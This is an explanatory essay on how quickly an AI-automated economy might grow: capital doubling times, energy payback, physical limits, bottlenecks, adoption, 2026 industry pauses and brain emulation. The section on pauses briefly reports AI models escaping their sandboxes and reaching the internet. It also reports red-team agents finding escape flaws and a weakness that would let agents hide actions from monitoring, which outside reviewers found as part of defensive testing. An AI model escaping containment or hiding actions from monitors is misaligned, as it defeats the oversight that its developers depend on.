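Here *x* is a list of what each industry produces in a year, and *g* is the growth rate. For each dollar of output, *A* gives the materials and services needed, *D* the replacements for worn-out capital, and *B* the capital itself. A surplus of furniture can't make up for a shortage of machine tools, so an economy with the wrong mix of industries wastes some of its output. In one mix, every industry grows at the same rate and nothing is left over. Von Neumann worked out how to find this mix. Its growth rate is the maximum self-reproduction rate, the fastest the economy can sustain if it reinvests everything.

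The table gives Binder's results as doubling times in months. Each row adds a cost to the row before. "Emergency" means operating day and night, as in wartime, with normal stops for maintenance.

| Costs included | Emergency operation | No stops at all |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computing | 11 | 7 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 12 | 7 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 14 | 9 |
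| Goods for people to consume | 26 | 15 |

The cost of robots and computers has little effect on the doubling time because they are cheap compared with the labour they replace. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes a $30,000 robot, which would pay for itself in about six weeks at a wage of $30 an hour. It also assumes that one server with eight AI chips could do the thinking of more than a hundred workers. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the economy would still double in about a year and a half under emergency operation.

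The computing figure is much less certain than the rest because it depends on an estimate of the human brain's processing power, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000. Binder accepts that growth could slow considerably if AI needed a thousand times more computing than he assumes, but he expects falling costs to solve the problem before long.

Binder's result broadly agrees with Davidson and Hadshar's but has a firmer basis. Their first estimate counts only the capital in manufacturing, but factories also depend on mines, power stations and building firms. Binder includes the capital in those industries too and still gets a doubling time of about a year.

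### The first few years

An economy can't grow at its maximum rate until it has the right mix of industries, and the US economy is far from that mix. To reach it, machinery would have to rise from about 1 percent of US output to 17 percent, and construction from about 5 percent to 20 percent. The machine tools needed for this shift are in short supply.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* begins with a simple model in which investors divert a share of national output into a fully robotic sector that reinvests everything it makes. If they divert 13 percent, roughly what the United States now spends on new physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they divert only 0.1 percent, doubling takes about twelve years. Because the robotic sector grows exponentially, starting with less than a hundredth of the investment delays the doubling by only about seven years, so a few determined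 investors could begin an industrial explosion without the rest of the economy taking part.

Binder then models the change industry by industry, without letting anyone's present consumption fall. In this model, machinery and metals double within months because they start from a small base. Electricity takes longest, about four years to double and another two to double again, because it is already a large industry and new power stations need a lot of capital. The number of robots rises from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

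Saving more than about 70 percent of output would barely help in this early period, because the factories that make factory equipment could not expand any faster. Scrapping unneeded buildings and machines would gain a few months at most, because much of the existing capital is housing, which cannot be turned into machine tools.

These early years matter more to a short forecast than the eventual doubling time. A one-year doubling time would give a thousandfold increase in ten years, but if AGI came tomorrow, the first doubling of the power supply would take four of those years. Robots that companies build before AGI would shorten that first doubling. Binder starts from an economy with almost no robots, but AI companies and carmakers are already investing in them.

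### Better methods and the delay in building

Today's factories are designed for expensive workers and cheap loans, but an automated economy would have the opposite. When Binder redesigns production for cheap labour, using only methods that industry has already used, his central estimate of the doubling time falls to between four and eight months.

Some of the savings are plausible, since robots don't need offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. Owners would also want cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. An economy that doubles every year grows about a billionfold in thirty years, so a machine that lasts that long would do nearly all its work after the economy had grown too large for its output to matter.

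The more surprising gain comes from older production methods. Since 1947, US industry has replaced workers with machinery, so each ton of steel now requires more capital. If robots made labour almost free, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers could support faster growth than a modern one with five. The maximum self-reproduction rate calculated from the US tables has fallen by more than half since 1947. But industries seventy years apart are hard to compare, and the fastest results depend on several uncertain adjustments at once, so a doubling time of eight months is easier to defend than one of four.

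An engineer who commented on the series proposed going further by building ordinary machines at about a fifth of their usual size. Most cutting and moving takes less time when parts are smaller, although ovens and electric motors don't benefit in the same way. The engineer roughly estimated a doubling time of five weeks, with a small share of the miniature factories making full-sized goods.

All these gains run into the time it takes to build anything. Let *a* be the new capital that each unit of capital produces in a year, and let τ be the delay before new capital starts work. The capital coming into use today was made by the smaller stock that existed τ years ago:

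growth in capital = *a* × capital τ years ago

If capital grows at a steady rate *g*, the earlier stock was smaller by a factor of exp(−*g*τ). Dividing both sides by today's capital gives:

*g* = *a* × exp(−*g*τ)

When τ is half a year, raising *a* from 1 to 4 raises *g* only from 0.70 to 1.71. Quadrupling factory productivity therefore makes the economy grow less than 2.5 times as fast. The table gives the doubling times in months.

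| New capital per unit of capital each year (*a*) | No delay | One-month delay | Six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 9.0 | 11.8 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

Delay hardly matters in the table's first row but dominates in the last. A superintelligence that invented far more productive factories would therefore gain little if each one still took half a year to build. *The AI Industrial Explosion* notes that most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days. It suggests that robot crews could finish in three to six months. The average delay would be about half that, because builders install materials throughout construction, some of them just before the plant opens. Cutting the average to a few weeks would mean giving up buildings that depend on slow steps, such as waiting for concrete to harden.

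### How soon an energy source can repay its own cost

Energy payback time is how long an energy source must run to produce the energy used to build it. If a solar panel's payback time is one year and all its energy goes into building new panels, the stock of panels can grow by at most 100% a year, compounded continuously, so it takes at least 8.3 months to double. Today's large solar farms have a payback time of about a year, which is close to the doubling times Binder found for the whole economy.

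Energy is therefore one of the first things a faster economy would have to improve. Building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the oil reserves. *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates that switching industry to solar power with four hours of battery storage, at the costs expected in 2030, would raise the doubling time from under eleven months to about a year and a half. One reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

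Most of the material in a solar panel is there to make it last for decades. Binder describes a panel that only has to last a year. It resembles the plastic sheeting that farmers roll out over fields, has light-absorbing layers half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, and is held down by steel staples. Each square metre weighs about 100 grams and supplies 40 watts on average. Batteries made from iron ore store energy for the night, and aluminium lines carry the power 1,000 kilometres.

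This system would take about ten days to generate the energy needed to build it. The panels account for less than two of those days and the batteries for two. Converters, cables and pylons account for the rest, so better panels alone would help very little.

A ten-day payback would allow a doubling time of about a week if building factories took no energy. But an aluminium smelting cell has to run for 16 days before it has processed as much energy as went into making it, and a plant for power electronics has to run for 151 days. In an economy that doubles every week or two, most factories are too new to have processed that much. Including the energy used to build factories raises the doubling time to 13 days, and adding construction delays raises it to 16. The doubling time stays between about ten days and a month across four versions of the design, with or without storage and long power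 lines, even if every shipment between production steps takes twelve days.

No one has built such a system, and some of its parts are unproven. The light-absorbing material isn't yet used on a large scale, and laboratories have tested one of the battery's catalysts for only hundreds of hours, not a year. The calculation also covers only energy. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up, but he is less sure about robots, vehicles and chips, which have longer supply chains. An economy of this kind would therefore take at least ten days to a month to double, and might take much longer.

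### Where molecular manufacturing would fit

Binder leaves molecular manufacturing out of these figures but argues that it would face the same physical limits. A molecular machine that stored energy overnight would depend on the same chemical bonds as any other battery, and one that sent power across a country would need the same kind of conductor. If molecular manufacturing had to do either, its doubling time would still be measured in weeks.

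An economy that used all its energy on the spot could double faster, limited mainly by the thickness of its panels. Binder can't rule out a doubling time of several days. As a rough check, turning carbon dioxide into 100 grams of solid carbon takes at least 3.3 megajoules, which a square metre of panel averaging 40 watts collects in about 23 hours. A thinner panel would need less carbon. The fastest algae and photosynthetic bacteria double every couple of hours, but they can't generate electricity or hold up a large structure, so they are weak evidence for an industry that must do both.

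This is much slower than Drexler's factory, which could copy itself in about an hour. Drexler's factory is faster because it gets its energy by partly burning its raw material, which someone else has to supply. The world produces about 4.5 billion tonnes of oil a year, or roughly 500 million kilograms an hour. If each factory used at least a kilogram an hour, about half a billion of them would need all of it. Starting from one factory and doubling every hour, it would take 29 hours to reach that number. Growth would then slow to the pace at which people or machines could supply more raw material. Hourly copying could therefore fill the world with small devices very quickly, but it could not keep an entire economy doubling every hour.

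### Room on Earth

Fast growth on Earth would not last for many doublings. The world now uses about 18 terawatts (trillion watts) of power. If Binder's panels covered all the land on Earth, they would supply about 6,000 terawatts, which is 333 times as much, or 8.4 doublings. An economy that doubled every year would reach that level in a little over eight years, and one that doubled every 16 days would reach it in less than five months.

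Long before that, panels would have replaced every farm, forest and city. If they covered 5 percent of the land, energy supply could double only about four times. Using the oceans would add a couple of doublings. Industry in space could add many more, but it would first take time to build.

Davidson and Hadshar make a similar calculation for robots, assuming that they use 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth and that each needs 100 watts, like a human body. That would be enough for 100 trillion robots. Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots existed when they wrote, so reaching that number would take a billionfold increase, or about 30 doublings. Under their middle assumption about falling costs, the doubling time would by then have dropped from a year to a few hours. Under their most optimistic assumption, it would be less than a second, which suggests that the trend can't continue that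 far.

The thirty doublings also overstate how much practice industry as a whole would get. Robots could multiply a billionfold because there are so few today, but the energy supply could double only about nine times before reaching the same limit. Industry would therefore get much less practice at building power stations, mines and furnaces than at building robots, which could hold back growth. Davidson and Hadshar mention this as a major uncertainty.

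Nuclear power would save land but add heat that the planet would not otherwise receive. At 1,000 terawatts, about six doublings from today, that heat would average two watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, similar to the warming effect of all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. Solar panels mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, although dark panels on pale desert would absorb more of it.

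Minerals would run short at different times. At 100 terawatts, the panels would need more iodine and caesium than the world's known reserves contain, so engineers would have to extract iodine from seawater and design panels without caesium. Tin would become scarce near 1,000 terawatts. Copper is a more general worry. The copper content of typical ores has fallen from about 2 percent in 1900 to 0.5 percent today. Below about 0.1 percent, copper atoms are bound within ordinary rock, and extracting them might take a hundred to a thousand times as much energy.

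Even so, poor ores would not slow growth much at first. Binder points out that mining is only about 1 percent of US output. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, making copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines ten times as capital-intensive lowers the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.77 a year. Aluminium, whose ore is plentiful, can also replace copper in most electrical equipment. For the first few doublings, scarce minerals would mainly raise costs rather than stop growth. The model is less reliable beyond that, because it can't predict what industry would do once a material had almost run out.

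### Chips, demand and likelihood

One reader of the series suggested that chip production could be the main bottleneck, but doubted it would prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion. Advanced chips depend on a few extremely complex machines with long delivery times, and extra money might not produce those machines much faster. djbinder replied that chips make up a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that industry could order more of them in advance to make up for the delay. He added that he hadn't studied the question in detail and that the bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector.

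That possibility seriously weakens the method. The tables record the average mix of inputs for a whole industry, and Binder treats the United States as though it made everything itself. But the most advanced chip-printing machines come from a single Dutch company, so the US tables don't show what it takes to make them. Older kinds of chip would be easier to produce in huge numbers, and they could run factory robots that didn't need the fastest processors. A chip shortage therefore seems more likely to slow the growth of AI than to stop factories from multiplying.

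Another reader asked who would buy a car every other day. Binder answers that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is enough demand for three or four doublings. After that, competition could keep growth going. If two countries started at the same size and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the output after two years. Such a lead would frighten a rival even if consumers wanted nothing more.

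A post-human state might not need much more growth than that. By Binder's figures, a 12-kilowatt server could run about 30 minds, each with the processing power of a human brain. Eight billion such minds would use 3.2 terawatts, a little less than the world's current electricity generation. If the estimate of the brain's processing power is roughly right, doubling the electricity supply could therefore be enough for machines to do most of the world's thinking.

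None of this establishes that an industrial explosion would happen. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that the analyses show such an explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood." Binder partly agrees. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he writes that economists who expect slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right. His calculation rules out one common reason for doubt, that factories and machines can't reproduce fast enough. It doesn't cover whether people would build, pay for and permit the first robots. Even if his doubling times are correct, growth could be slow if robots stayed clumsy for a decade after AGI or governments kept them out of mines and building sites.

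## Tasks that resist automation, slow adoption and deliberate delay

Binder's one-year doubling time applies to an economy in which machines do every job. If people still had to do some jobs, those jobs could hold back all the others. Firms might also take years to put AI workers to use, and governments or AI companies might decide to slow the process.

### Why a few slow tasks can hold back the rest

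Two tasks are complements when more of one is little use without more of the other. A restaurant that buys a machine to chop vegetables instantly can still serve only as many dinners as its cooks can fry. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applies this idea to AI. It starts from the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slower ones take up more of it. Overall growth therefore comes to depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

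The same could happen in research. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) points out that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of such tasks.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on the argument. Their results depend heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below one, every task remains essential, and they use 0.3. Suppose that AI did some tasks instantly and in unlimited amounts, and nothing else changed. Output would then rise by this factor:

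gain = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here *s* is the share of national income that now pays for those tasks. Software accounts for about 2 percent, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1 percent. Cognitive work accounts for perhaps a third, and automating all of it would raise output by less than a fifth. If σ were 0.75 instead of 0.3, automating all cognitive work would more than triple output.

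AGI would automate essentially all cognitive work, but a gain of only a fifth is weaker evidence against the fast forecasts than it appears, because the calculation leaves the former office workers idle. If they took manual jobs and doubled the manual workforce, output would rise by nearly half, even with σ at 0.3. The calculation also leaves out robots, which AGI could control. The figure is therefore a reasonable guide to an economy with AGI only while robots are few, before factories start making them in large numbers.

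### The simulated growth paths

To simulate the coming decades, Jones and Tonetti first estimated how quickly machines took over work in the past. They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took over each one, a measurement they call "heroic". By this count, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If machines had kept improving after 1950 but taken over no new tasks, at least 87 percent of the productivity growth since then would not have happened.

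In the simulation, growth funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks. In one version, machines everywhere improve at the rate they have in private business as a whole, and in the other at the rate they have in the computer industry.

| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth of machines, minus that of people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
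| Economic growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Economic growth later | 2.5% in 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| If machines can eventually do every task | Same path for about 75 years, then explosive growth | Infinite income before 2060 |

On the slow path, people in 2060 are only 13 percent richer than they would have been with no acceleration, but this path is very close to the threshold for explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti calculate Φ, which measures how strongly growth feeds back into more growth, and growth explodes if Φ is above 1. Φ is 2.06 in the computer-industry version and 0.95 in the private-business version, where growth would still reach 19 percent a year in the very long run. Slightly different inputs could raise Φ above 1 on the slow path, though the acceleration would still take generations.

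Both paths extrapolate past rates of automation rather than starting from AGI, and the fast one starts at about twice the real economy's growth rate. The dates are therefore weak evidence of how long a transition would take once AI could do all cognitive work. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to a talk by Jones, predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner. It gives Jones's fastest figure for that year as 13 percent, so Jones may have revised his numbers upwards since March. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

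### If people still had to do one task in twenty

Suppose AI and robots did 95 percent of tasks in unlimited amounts, and people had to do the other 5 percent. If every product needed all the tasks in fixed proportions, output could rise at most 20-fold, because the share of the workforce doing the remaining tasks could grow only from a twentieth to the whole.

The limit changes if tasks can partly replace one another, or if workers whose jobs disappear don't move to other work. The table applies Jones and Tonetti's formulas, starting from an economy in which people do every task.

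| | Freed workers stay idle | Freed workers do the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions (σ near 0) | No gain | 20-fold |
| Some substitution (σ = 0.3) | 3.6-fold | 72-fold |

Sceptics think such limits put a ceiling on output. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, published in The Gradient, draws on Aghion, Jones and Jones to argue that automating most tasks has very different effects from automating all of them. In Jones and Tonetti's model, an economy that reaches the ceiling can then grow only as fast as people get better at the remaining tasks, a rate the model assumes to be 0.5 percent a year.

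Binder uses the same arithmetic to reach the opposite conclusion. A 20-fold increase is a little over four doublings. On his figures, the first doubling might take about five years and the rest about a year each, so the economy could grow for eight or nine years before it ran short of people. He thinks someone would probably have automated the last tasks too by then.

Binder has the better argument for a world that already has AGI. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people might keep include running a kindergarten, playing professional sport and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Leaving these jobs to people would not stop a steelworks from expanding. Jones and Tonetti also mention rewiring a renovated building, which could slow construction, but a capable robot could presumably learn to do it.

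The limit on growth could still be much lower than 20-fold. By Jones and Tonetti's count, people now do only 19 percent of all tasks. If the 5 percent that resist automation means 5 percent of all tasks, those tasks are about a quarter of what people still do. Moving everyone onto them would then raise output less than fourfold if tasks must be done in fixed proportions. Extra workers also help only where a task is short of workers. More workers would not make concrete harden faster or shorten the time a clinical trial must follow its patients.

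A ceiling on national income would not necessarily prevent a post-human state. Coey (2025) argues that total growth could stagnate while AI transformed much of the economy and greatly raised living standards. If robots made cars almost free, people would spend most of their money on whatever stayed expensive, and national income would mostly measure that spending. Even if national income could only quadruple, the electricity supply could still double, which is roughly what machines would need to do most of the world's thinking.

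### Would AI workers spread like machines or like hired staff?

In a 2010 study of 15 technologies in 166 countries, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. The lag was much shorter for newer technologies, such as the internet, than for steamships. In later work with Martí Mestieri, Comin found that poor countries now get new technologies almost as early as rich ones but have fallen further behind in how heavily they use them, so a technology can arrive sooner without coming into heavy use sooner.

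AI has spread quickly by these standards. Binder notes that people adopted generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. Firms have adopted AI more slowly. In the US Census Bureau's regular business survey, the share using AI rose from about 4 percent in late 2023 to nearly 10 percent in August 2025, almost three years after the release of ChatGPT. Those figures predate the most capable AI agents. The survey also counts firms that use AI for only one task, so it does not measure how much work firms have handed over to AI.

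Binder expects AI workers after AGI to spread more like skilled employees than like cars or trains. 80,000 Hours similarly expects them to step into existing jobs. The comparison with employees works well for office jobs that people already do remotely. It works less well where mistakes are dangerous, because a fault in an AI model would appear in every copy at once, whereas one bad accountant harms one firm. Hospitals and banks would therefore have good reason to test an AI worker for longer than they test a person. Robots would spread like other machines, since someone has to build each one.

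Binder also argues that a few years of slow adoption would be negligible, because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is true when forecasting the calendar date of the transition. But when forecasting how long the transition would take after AGI arrives, a delay of a few years would turn months into years.

Slow adoption matters least in the early stages. AI companies could use their own systems for AI research without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt them, and a few willing investors could pay for the first robot factories. Slow adoption matters more in the later stages, especially in giving ordinary people new capacities, because doctors, regulators and patients would have to accept unfamiliar treatments.

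### Pauses and calls for a slower pace in 2026

Until 2026, deliberate delay was mostly theoretical in these forecasts. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that progress might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of setting the pace together.

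*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the company's closed environment for testing models. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the mood that month to a caution flag in a motor race, though the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. On 12 September, the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

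President Donald Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites press reports from the following days in which he played down the calls for one and said that reining in AI required only a smart president. It also quotes his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" However, his government has planned or imposed some restraints. Siegler mentions a White House plan to vet the most advanced models before their wide release, and Binder notes that the government briefly placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because of its hacking abilities.

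OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used the time to move training into offline environments and had teams of AI agents try to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape sandboxes and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

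The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the repairs.

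In November, Pachocki proposed that companies agree on a speed limit based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Companies would promise not to pass a set score until they could monitor their models well enough. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures as 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its latest models. Perplexity as usually defined can't fall below 1, so these figures are presumably on another scale, such as its logarithm. Pachocki didn't say what the first limit should be, and he conceded that better reasoning methods can make a model more capable without changing its score. Thezvi's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI released two more models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, around the same time.

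The longest announced delay came on 30 November, when Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic would postpone the initial training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that no safety incident prompted the decision. Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei said would make up for part of the delay.

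Amodei also proposed principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess risks before every training run, give independent assessors the same access as employees, and submit to tests by a regulator that could ban a release. Hours later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence. By early December 2026, the companies had made no binding agreement to slow down.

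### Competition and restraint

Binder thinks that regulation would slow an automated economy but that a complete ban would be very hard to maintain. If one US state banned the robots, the factories would go to a neighbouring state. If only the United States banned them, China would soon have far more industry, and if both countries did, they would have to stop every other country from getting the technology. The temptation to abandon the ban would remain, because any country that did so would be vastly richer within a few years.

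Rendall and colleagues describe a similar problem with AI itself. Building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so the least careful developer might finish first. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Even if governments limited the largest computers, better algorithms would probably let someone eventually build superintelligence on ordinary hardware.

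The events of 2026 disprove the strongest version of this argument, that no company would ever slow down alone. OpenAI stopped its most valuable work twice without a promise from any rival, and Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks after its initial public offering. But these pauses lasted days or weeks, and other research continued. OpenAI's pauses also followed containment failures, which would have been a reason to stop even if it had no competitors. Amodei himself says only a law can ensure that everyone complies.

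Competition with China may put less pressure on American companies than their government assumes. Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is racing towards superintelligence, though they warn that it might start if Americans insist that a race is under way. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. If US companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would also lose about six months of models to learn from. Limits on computing or on automated research would reduce the US lead, but probably not eliminate it.

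These estimates assume today's pace of research. If AGI made research in China ten times as fast, companies there could close a seven-month gap in about three weeks. A six-week pause by the leader would then be much riskier and would give up progress that now takes sixty weeks. Restraint would therefore be hardest to sustain when it could lengthen the transition most.

All the pauses so far have come before AGI, so they may have postponed the start of the transition, but they didn't directly lengthen it. They could even shorten it, because chip factories keep working while training stops, and a delayed AGI would have more computers to run on. New laws or a habit of pausing could lengthen the transition if they persisted after AGI arrived.

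A forecaster can account for deliberate delay by estimating its probability separately from the technical timeline. Suppose the technology alone would need one year, but there is a 30 percent chance of a two-year halt and a 10 percent chance of a ban that holds for twenty years. The median forecast is still one year, because no delay happens in 60 percent of cases, but the average rises to 3.6 years. Most of that increase comes from the unlikely long ban, so two forecasters who agree about the technology could still give very different averages if they disagree about how likely the ban is.

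## From abundant production to a post-human state

Even with superintelligence and cheap robots, changing people's bodies or minds would require both their agreement and either medicine or brain scanning.

### Machines that do most of the thinking

The number of artificial minds depends first on the number of chips. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, Binder (2026) uses the *AI 2027* forecast of the world's stock of AI chips, measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. The forecast is 18 million at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. Binder also cites a central estimate that the brain's cognitive work takes 10^15 operations a second, roughly what one H100 performs when running AI. At one mind per chip, the 2027 stock would run 100 million minds, equal to a little over 1 percent of the world's population.

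If the stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach eight billion late in 2032. The estimate of how much computation a brain needs could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred either way. If the brain needs a hundred times less computation, the chips of 2027 could already run ten billion minds. If it needs a hundred times more, the stock would reach eight billion in about 2037.

The count is more pessimistic for today's models. By Binder's figures, one running copy of a frontier model occupies 8 to 16 H100s, so 100 million chips would run only 6 to 12 million copies. If only the number of chips grew, reaching eight billion copies would take seven or eight years. If the computing needed to run a model of a given ability also kept falling tenfold a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated, it would take about two years.

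All these dates assume that AGI exists by then. If AGI arrived in 2027, its owners might have to wait years for enough chips, whereas by 2035 enough chips might already exist.

More efficient chips could ease the power constraint. Eight billion minds would use 3.2 terawatts on Binder's earlier figures, but Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that chips of the present kind could become about 200 times more efficient. Even a 100-fold gain would cut the demand to 32 gigawatts, around 1 percent of the world's electricity. Running these minds requires no clinical trials or consent to medical procedures, so this test could easily be met first. It is also undemanding, since eight billion copies of an average office worker would meet it.

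### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation means copying a particular brain into a computer closely enough that the copy works as the original did. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap sets out the steps: scan the brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a working model, then run the model with a real or simulated body. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the roadmap's distinction between simulation, which reproduces behaviour, and emulation, which also reproduces the processes inside the brain. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate their style, but it would probably invent a childhood memory that the diary left out, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or lack it.

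The table combines their figures with more recent ones.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About ten complete maps | About half the neurons |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, tracing unfinished | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | 166,000 | Complete | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons |
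| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny regions, in patients |

In the human sample, researchers had fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

The newest map of the fruit fly brain dates from 3 September 2026. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, call it the largest brain map to date, and Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* gives Google's count of 125 million connections. Within days, people had a virtual version of the fly playing video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault replied that nobody had uploaded a fly. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), he found that most of the demonstrations he could check lacked a full loop from the senses to movement. The fly that played a rhythm game had learned one track and couldn't play others.

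In March, a startup called Eon Systems had made the bigger claim that it had connected an emulated fly brain to a virtual body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the brain model came from a paper published in 2024, and Eon hadn't released its new work linking the model to the body. The company plans to emulate a mouse within two years, though nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain. Even a complete map may not be enough, since the roundworm's wiring has been known for nearly forty years and there is still no faithful emulation of it.

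Brain mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost at about $16,500 per neuron for the original roundworm map and roughly $100 for recent zebrafish work. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Binder estimates about $4 billion for the human scan, assuming faster microscopes and tissue chemically swollen to make small details visible. His figure excludes checking the map, which he expects AI to do almost for free. The scan would need 16,000 microscopes running for a year.

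Building a working model of the brain may be harder than scanning it. Scientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to a signal over milliseconds. They know much less about how connections strengthen, weaken, appear and vanish over hours or weeks, and most emulations so far keep them fixed. An emulation with fixed connections might talk sensibly for a few minutes but couldn't form a lasting memory. If the rules for changing connections were slightly wrong, Binder expects the effect to resemble long-term drug use, with the person recognisable but altered. He thinks it quite possible that the first uploads would be "effectively drunk or insane".

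He then asks how long all this would take if AGI arrived tomorrow and superintelligence removed every delay that wasn't physical:

- three to twelve months to learn the rules, because each batch of laboratory neurons needs one to three months to mature;
- two to four months to scan, emulate and test at least one mouse;
- two to four months to scan a human.

The ranges add up to 7 to 20 months. Binder gives about six months as the very optimistic case and says it could easily take more than twelve. These are rough estimates, many of them made with an AI's help, but the biological waiting times are hard to dispute, and they make a human emulation within weeks of AGI very unlikely. Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 review, guesses that without AGI a human emulation would arrive in the late 2040s, with an error of 20 to 50 years.

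Emulation could produce the first post-human person fairly early, but it could not change whole populations until scanning people and running their emulations both became enormously cheaper. Each emulation would need about 20,000 H100s, cost $40,000 an hour and run at up to five times human speed. All the AI chips in the 2027 forecast could run 5,000 emulations if they did nothing else. Running everyone would take 1.6 million times as many chips, or nearly 16 years of growth at 2.5-fold a year. At 700 watts each, those chips would draw about 19 times the power that Binder's solar panels could supply if they covered all the land on Earth. Scanning a million people a year would take 16 billion microscopes.

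### Medical nanorobots

Robert Freitas's medical nanorobots would change people without replacing their bodies. His best-known design, from 1998, is the respirocyte, an artificial red blood cell. It is a hard sphere a thousandth of a millimetre across that would store oxygen at up to 1,000 atmospheres and pump it out where the body needed it. By his calculations, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red cells. A litre of fluid containing respirocytes might let someone hold their breath for up to four hours. His later designs would digest bacteria in the blood or replace damaged chromosomes inside cells, which could matter for ageing.

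These are engineering studies, and nobody has made any of the devices. A respirocyte has about 18 billion atoms, nearly a thousand times as many as Drexler's simplest assembler, and a litre of the fluid would hold about a million billion respirocytes. Freitas's medicine therefore needs many working molecular factories before the first trial can start. The closest existing devices are much simpler. Researchers have folded DNA into tiny containers that release a clotting agent inside tumours, and have tested them in mice.

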